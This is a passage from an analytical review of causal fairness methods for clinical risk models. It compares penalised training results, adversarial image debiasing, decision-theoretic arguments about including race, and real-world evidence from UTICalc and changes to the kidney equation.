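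Removing the chosen effects probably doesn't fully explain the penalised models' low accuracy. In the heart-attack baseline, the spurious effect was −0.005. Penalising just that effect lowered the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.673 and left a spurious effect of −0.010. In the diabetes model, penalising a spurious effect of 0.003 reduced the AUROC to 0.518, close to chance. Removing effects this small should barely reduce accuracy, so either the training went badly or the penalised models differed from the baseline in some other way. Training the same networks in the same way with λ = 0 would help show which, but the smallest λ that Kashyap and colleagues report trying was 0.1.

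### Lupus

For lupus, the aim was to reduce only the direct effect.

| | AUROC | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.625 | −0.038 | −0.012 |
| Unawareness | 0.726 | −0.089 | 0.010 |
| Fair resampling | 0.699 | −0.022 | −0.008 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.680 | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.654 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.618 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
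| Greedy selection | 0.577 | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Penalty on direct | 0.511 | −0.002 | 0.001 |

Several models appear both fairer and more accurate than the baseline, but the baseline may have been poorly fitted. Dropping race and gender raised the AUROC by 0.10, and a well-trained model should rarely gain that much from losing two inputs. The AUROC intervals are also wide, from 0.565 to 0.678 for the baseline and from 0.613 to 0.741 for the model with "unbiased" features.

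Penalising three effects gave a higher AUROC (0.654) than penalising only one of them (0.511), though both models ended with the same direct effect. If both training runs had found the best model available to them, the extra constraints could not have improved the fit to the training data. Chance in training and testing therefore seems to matter about as much as the choice of method in this trial.

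### Schizophrenia

For schizophrenia, the main aim was to reduce the direct effect, and most of the methods cost little accuracy.

| | AUROC | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.759 | 0.120 | 0.015 | −0.069 |
| Greedy selection | 0.758 | −0.004 | 0.040 | −0.063 |
| Unawareness | 0.756 | 0.014 | 0.037 | −0.066 |
| Penalty on indirect | 0.755 | 0.177 | 0.025 | −0.051 |
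| Penalty on spurious | 0.755 | 0.194 | 0.015 | −0.054 |
| Penalty on direct | 0.752 | −0.002 | −0.027 | −0.082 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.739 | −0.003 | 0.055 | −0.066 |
| Fair resampling | 0.732 | 0.008 | −0.010 | −0.061 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.698 | 0.007 | 0.015 | −0.042 |

Greedy selection brought the direct effect close to zero and lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Dropping race and gender did almost as well. In both models the estimated indirect effect more than doubled, as it would if other entries in the record partly substituted for the race field. The intervals are too wide to be sure that the effect increased.

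When Kashyap and colleagues penalised only the indirect effect, the direct effect rose from 0.120 to 0.177 and the indirect effect did not fall. When they penalised only the spurious effect, the direct effect rose to 0.194. Plečko and Bareinboim's formula is meant to prevent this by also penalising any change in the effects the hospital wants to keep, but Kashyap and colleagues describe their single-effect versions as penalising only the chosen effect.

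Successfully removing the direct effect can widen the overall difference in flag rates between Black and White patients, which is the sum of the three effects. The baseline model flags Black patients 6.6 percentage points more often than White patients. After the penalty on the direct effect, it flags them 11.1 points less often, because the direct effect no longer offsets the large negative spurious effect. In the recorded diagnoses, Black patients have the condition 1.9 points more often.

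### Equalized odds and fair representations

Two of the ten alternatives came from outside causal fairness. One penalizes unequal true and false positive rates, based on the equalized odds criterion. The other, learning fair representations, compresses the record into a form that hides the attribute but should still predict the outcome.

| AUROC | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
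|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.759 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.479 | 0.618 | 0.492 | 0.431 |
| Fair representations | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 |

Nearly all of these models have direct and indirect effects close to zero simply because they predict almost nothing. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that such methods can't maintain reasonable performance. But for lupus, their model with the equalized odds penalty was about as accurate as the baseline and had almost no direct effect.

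The schizophrenia result also suggests that the training failed, not that the criterion is flawed. An AUROC of 0.431 means that the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.569, and reversing its flags would leave the differences in true and false positive rates just as small. So a better model that met the criterion equally well was available.

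### How far the ranking of methods carries over

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every disease, and their results support this. Resampling did well for heart attack and diabetes, but greedy selection did better than resampling for schizophrenia and badly for lupus. A hospital therefore has good reason to try several methods, including the simple ones.

The trials provide less evidence of how much each method reduces performance in general. The bootstrap intervals may not reflect how much the results would change if the researchers trained the models again. For the first three diseases, the estimated direct effects probably include information about the attribute from elsewhere in the record. AUROC measures agreement with recorded diagnoses, so a model that stopped reproducing clinicians' mistakes would also lose AUROC.

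Calibration separates the methods more sharply than AUROC does. If the paper's calibration figures are average errors, the resampled models were off by 0.011 for heart attack and 0.017 for diabetes, compared with almost 0.39 for both baselines. A doctor who reads a score as a probability would be much better served by the resampled models. But such a large difference is unlikely to come from removing a causal effect, so resampling probably differed from the other methods in another part of the training as well. (Calibration alone is not enough. The useless fair-representation model for heart attack also scored 0.011, presumably by giving nearly everyone the average risk.)

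### Medical images

All these methods need a list of mediators, which an X-ray doesn't provide. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues (2024) describe a method for images and other data with very many variables. In their graph, the sensitive attribute can influence an image by affecting whether the patient has the disease, which then appears in the image. They accept this route. They call any other influence on the image the direct route, and want to remove it.

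They prove that the direct effect is zero if, among patients with the same diagnosis, the image contains no information about the attribute. The developer therefore never has to estimate a counterfactual. The training sets two networks against each other:

1. A generator makes small changes to the image.
2. A discriminator receives the changed image and the diagnosis and tries to guess the patient's attribute.
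3. The generator learns to make the discriminator fail while keeping the changed image useful for diagnosis.

The diagnostic model stays fixed. Once trained, the generator needs only the image, so it works for new patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chest X-rays, with over 370,000 and 224,000 images, and on genetic and clinical data from patients with lung cancer. They report that it balanced accuracy and fairness better than the methods they compared it with, including other adversarial ones. They measured fairness by equal opportunity (equal true positive rates), equalized odds and demographic parity, which are all group measures.

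They justify using equalized odds by proving that it holds whenever their condition on the image holds. But a model can also satisfy equalized odds while the image still reveals the patient's race, so satisfying it doesn't prove that the direct effect is gone. A discriminator's failure to predict race doesn't prove it either, since a stronger network might succeed.

The method also assumes the recorded diagnosis is correct. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in Black patients, the generator would learn to preserve the features that predict the biased label.

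## Whether removing an effect helps patients

A model can satisfy a path-specific criterion and still leave patients worse off. If a score ignores a real difference in risk between groups, as with lupus, it will be wrong for at least one group. Some patients in that group will then fall on the wrong side of the treatment threshold and either miss care they need or receive care they don't need.

### Counting the missed cases

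In an invented example, a hospital offers a diabetes prevention programme to patients whose risk is at least 10%. It has 10,000 Black and 10,000 White patients, and the only risk factor on record is blood sugar. Blood sugar has the same distribution in both groups, but Black patients' true risk is 4 percentage points higher at every blood sugar level.

| Blood sugar | Patients in each group | True risk, White | True risk, Black | Score without race |
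|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5,000 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Higher | 2,000 | 15% | 19% | 17% |

In an accurate model, race has a direct effect of 4 points on predicted risk. A model without race can only predict the average risk at each patient's blood sugar level, which is 2 points too low for Black patients and 2 points too high for White patients.

With accurate scores, the hospital offers the programme to 5,000 Black and 2,000 White patients. Without race in the model, it offers the programme to the same 2,000 White patients but only 2,000 Black patients. This satisfies demographic parity, but 3,000 Black patients with a risk of 11% lose their places, and 330 of them will develop diabetes. The programme now reaches 36% of the Black patients who will develop diabetes, instead of 67%.

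The figure of 330 overstates the harm, because most of the 3,000 would never have developed diabetes. The hospital's threshold of 10% implies that ten places are worth providing if they reach one future case. By that standard, 3,000 places need to reach 300 cases. These reach 330, so the net loss is equivalent to 30 cases. Lowering the threshold to 9% would give the 3,000 Black patients their places back, but it would also give places to 3,000 White patients with a risk of 7%. Those additional places would reach only 210 cases, 90 fewer than needed to make them worthwhile.

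### Why leaving out information lowers expected health

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, prove that such losses are general. In the example, treating a patient with risk r has a net value of r − 0.10, measured in cases reached, and not treating has a value of 0. A clinician who wants the best expected result gets the larger of the two. At the middle blood sugar level, the average risk is 9%, so a clinician who ignores race treats nobody and gains 0. A clinician who uses race gains 0.01 for each Black patient and 0 for each White patient, or 0.005 on average. For any threshold t,

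E[max(r − t, 0)] ≥ max(E[r] − t, 0),

where the average is over patients with the same record but different races. The two sides are equal only if race never changes the best treatment. The size of the loss is the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by what they would have gained. Here that is 15% × 0.01 = 0.0015 per patient, which again comes to 30 cases among 20,000 patients.

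No racial group does worse when clinicians use race, because each group gets the treatment that suits its own risk. This holds whether race stands for ancestry, poverty or something else, as long as it helps to predict the disease. The same reasoning applies to any other predictor, so it is also an argument against removing indirect effects.

Manski and colleagues extend the model to include an earlier period in which society can prevent disease, for example through economic policy. They accept that racism may cause much of the difference in risk and that prevention may be the right response. But once a patient arrives with a given risk, the clinician still does best by using all available information.

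FRAX, the fracture risk calculator, has separate American versions for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients. Critics of this separation fear that lower scores for Black patients will leave their osteoporosis untreated. Defenders reply that treatment differs between racial groups even at the same fracture risk, and that accurate scores make this inequality visible.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

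- The recorded outcome is the one that matters to the patient.
- Clinicians know the true risks.
- Treating one patient doesn't affect another.
- The value of treatment for a given outcome doesn't depend on race.

Relaxing the last assumption would, if anything, make race more useful. The other three are more important, and each fails in some clinical settings.

### How large the loss is

Many of the training methods lowered AUROC, but a fall in AUROC doesn't show how many patients would get different care. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used survey data on about 18,000 American adults to count the decisions that differed between models with and without race, at a 1.5% screening threshold.

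The model without race was badly calibrated. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Yet the models with and without race gave the same recommendation for 84% of Asian patients, 93% of White patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients. If screening costs $100 in money and inconvenience, using race was worth about $1.50 per person on average. It was worth almost $8 for Asian patients and close to nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

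In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues found the same pattern for three other diseases. In the table, one unit of net benefit is the value of correctly treating or screening one patient with the disease, before subtracting the cost.

| | Same recommendation with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Added by using race |
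|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small because recommendations change only for patients near the threshold, where treatment is only slightly better or worse than no treatment. In the invented example, the 3,000 patients who lost their places had a risk just 1 point above the threshold.

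The 2025 study assumed that the existing models with race were accurate, and it produced scores without race by averaging over racial groups. A new model trained without race might partly compensate by using other variables, so the true gains from including race could be even smaller.

These results apply only to leaving race out of a model, which removes the direct effect. Removing an indirect effect can mean discarding predictors such as blood pressure or chest pain, which differ between individuals as well as between groups. That could change many more decisions, including decisions about patients far from the threshold.

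### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues make a broader objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). Their example is a college that can admit only some of its applicants, much as a hospital programme may have limited places. The college's stakeholders want more graduates but differ in how much they also value racial diversity. They agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race.

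A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could afford another policy that every one of these stakeholders prefers. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is true of any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, for almost every possible population. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are so rare that a population chosen at random would have no chance of being one. The main conditions are:

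- The criterion applies within a finite number of subgroups, at least two of which contain people of every race.
- The value of admitting people varies continuously, without large clusters at exactly the same value.
- Every racial group includes some people worth admitting.

A second theorem concerns criteria that must hold for every individual record, as in Kusner's counterfactual fairness. Applied to treatment, the proof starts with the patient who has the highest probability of being treated. The criterion requires the same average probability across all the records this patient might have had as a member of another race. Since no record can have a higher probability, every one of those records must have the same one. If the patient could have had any record in the other group, everyone in that group must have the highest probability, and repeating the argument shows that everyone in the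 first group must too. The policy must therefore treat all patients with the same probability. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied the criterion admitted everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score.

If the record also includes age, and race doesn't affect age, decisions can depend only on age. There is also an exception when changing race shifts everyone's record by the same amount, as in the earlier linear example where W = X + noise. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such shifts are rare in practice.

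Both results are less damaging to narrow constraints. If a hospital excludes only the direct route, changing a patient's race along that route leaves the record unchanged, so the second theorem implies only that decisions must ignore race. They can still depend on the whole record. The first theorem, as stated, requires the criterion to hold in at least two subgroups, so it doesn't cover an NDE of zero averaged over all patients. It also doesn't quantify how much better the preferred policy is, and the screening studies suggest the difference may be small when only race is missing.

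The theorem also assumes that stakeholders judge a policy only by whom it admits, so it doesn't cover people who object to the use of race in itself. The policies these stakeholders prefer may set a different threshold for each race, which such people would oppose.

### Wrong labels, missing causes and trust

The recorded outcome may be wrong. Suppose that in the diabetes example, Black patients' extra 4 points came entirely from mistaken diagnoses. The 3,000 patients at the middle level would then have a true risk of 7%. The model that includes race would still enrol them in the programme, at a net loss equivalent to 90 cases, whereas the model without race would correctly leave them out.

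For the same reason, Mhasawade and colleagues warn that fitting a separate model for each group, a common remedy for poor calibration, can create the unfairness it was meant to prevent. So if a causal path transmits only error, removing it should improve care. The proof by Manski and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it assumes the outcome is accurate.

Race may also be a proxy for something a hospital could measure, as it probably is in predicting type 2 diabetes. Manski and colleagues agree that better measures could make race unnecessary, and according to The EDU Ledger, Manski thinks data on genes and patients' environments would improve predictions. But the variables available now may not be enough. In the diabetes screening study, the model without race was still miscalibrated after Coots and colleagues added waist circumference, family history, income, insurance and access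 to food.

Using race may do harm that a risk calculation leaves out. The EDU Ledger quotes Jones, a critic who fears that when doctors use race, people take this as proof that "race is real". Manski (2021) replies in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that he knows of no research on how many Americans object to the practice, and that some objectors might accept it if the health benefit were large enough.

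Where the benefit is small, even a modest loss of trust could outweigh it. In the invented example, using race gains the equivalent of 30 cases. Each Black patient at the highest blood sugar level gains 0.09 from the programme, so the whole benefit of using race would disappear if distrust kept a sixth of those 2,000 patients away. Nobody has shown that using race reduces attendance by this much, or affects it at all.

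### Scarce help, burdens and errors in both directions

The GUIDE panel's distinction between wanting a favourable estimate and wanting an accurate one comes from *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020), which calls predictions of the first kind "polar". A high score is welcome in some polar predictions but not in others, and the two cases call for different choices.

If the diabetes programme had only 2,000 places, allocating them by accurate scores would give them all to Black patients with a risk of 19% and reach 380 cases. Allocating them by scores that leave out race would divide the places equally between the two groups and reach 340 cases. A direct effect that reflects need therefore does more good per changed decision when places are rationed than when they are not. Coots and colleagues found the same when they assumed that only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could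 get statins. Using race then added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533.

But White patients with a risk of 15% now lose their places, so it is no longer true that nobody does worse. A hospital has to decide whether to reach the most cases or share places in some other way. There is a strong case for keeping a direct effect that reflects greater need in a disadvantaged group, but keeping one that reflects lower past spending on that group would take help away from people who need it.

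A high score can burden a patient by leading to a stigmatising diagnosis or contributing to involuntary commitment. When a score can have these consequences, the case for removing a direct effect is strongest if there is outside evidence of overdiagnosis, as there is for schizophrenia.

A low score can also burden patients. One calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally, and it used to include race and ethnicity. The UCSF Bixby Center reports evidence that some clinicians used it to steer Black and Latina patients towards another caesarean. Many patients who wanted a vaginal birth gave its estimate little weight, so the harm depended partly on how clinicians used the calculator.

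In decisions about biopsies or statins, errors in either direction harm patients, and Pfohl and colleagues assign a value to each kind of harm. They note that counterfactual fairness gives a patient and her counterfactual twin the same expected benefit only if a positive prediction always helps, and helps equally whether or not she has the disease. Neither condition holds for a biopsy. The hospital should therefore keep direct and indirect effects that reflect disease, and remove only those for which it has evidence of error.

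### What the GUIDE panel recommends

The panel behind GUIDE adopted 31 items, each with the agreement of at least 75% of the members who voted. It did not recommend removing race from every model, but set the conditions for its use described earlier. It also asks:

- developers to explain why they considered race, and to set out the possible harms and benefits
- developers to report a model's performance in each racial group
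- clinicians and health systems to tell patients when a model uses race
- users of rationing models to keep checking who receives the resources

Ladin and colleagues use their diabetes model to illustrate the case for including race. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of participants without race in the model and 51% with it. They also acknowledge the diabetes screening study, and say that leaving race out may often be preferable for individual decisions, even where including it would improve accuracy.

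The panel prefers calibration and AUROC to measures that depend on a threshold. To show why, Ladin and colleagues simulated two groups with disease rates of 7.1% and 13.0% and scored them with the formula that generated the data. Calibration was perfect and AUROC was about 0.68 in both groups. Yet at a 10% threshold, the model identified 42% of cases in the first group and 78% in the second. A hospital that equalised these rates would have to make a correct model less accurate. The panel asks developers to check separately for label bias.

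### Evidence from use in care

UTICalc estimates the chance that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. A risk of at least 2% is the threshold for taking a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used race and gave Black children lower scores. In 2022, its developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and previous urinary tract infections. Sensitivity stayed at about 95% and specificity at about 35%.

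Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The new version came closer to catching infections at the same rate in Black children and other children, and it changed many recommendations.

| | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
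| No change | 78 | 137 |

The estimated value of the resulting care hardly changed, from 0.9504 with the old version to 0.9499 with the new one (higher is better). The difference in value between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues report that this reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), although it is about three times its reported standard deviation, which would usually indicate significance. They calculated these values from a decision tree and the costs of care, and did not follow the children. The new version also added two predictors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race.

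For kidney transplants, researchers have observed the treatment that patients received. Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 candidates to examine the policy of crediting Black patients with waiting time they had lost under the old kidney equation (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 patients gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The study measures the effect of compensating patients for an old formula, not the effect of using a new one.

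UNOS, which runs the American transplant system, examined the earlier switch to an equation without race (UNOS, 2024). Black candidates' chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates and in every other group, so the new equation may not be the reason.

Correcting a formula doesn't help patients whose records are incomplete. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for extra waiting time. Only 109 received it, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. Patients who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed are probably the least likely to have those results, so unequal access to care may limit the benefit of removing the direct effect.

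The same kidney equation also affects who can take metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid when a patient's kidney function seems too low. Manski and colleagues cite research showing that when doctors began using the equation with race, more Black patients qualified for the drug and the racial gap in its use narrowed. Removing race could therefore improve Black patients' access to transplants while reducing their access to metformin.

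None of these changes put a path-specific criterion into use. UTICalc's developers and the transplant system removed race from a formula without setting targets for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Kashyap and colleagues set such targets, but they tested their models on past records, so no clinician acted on the new scores.
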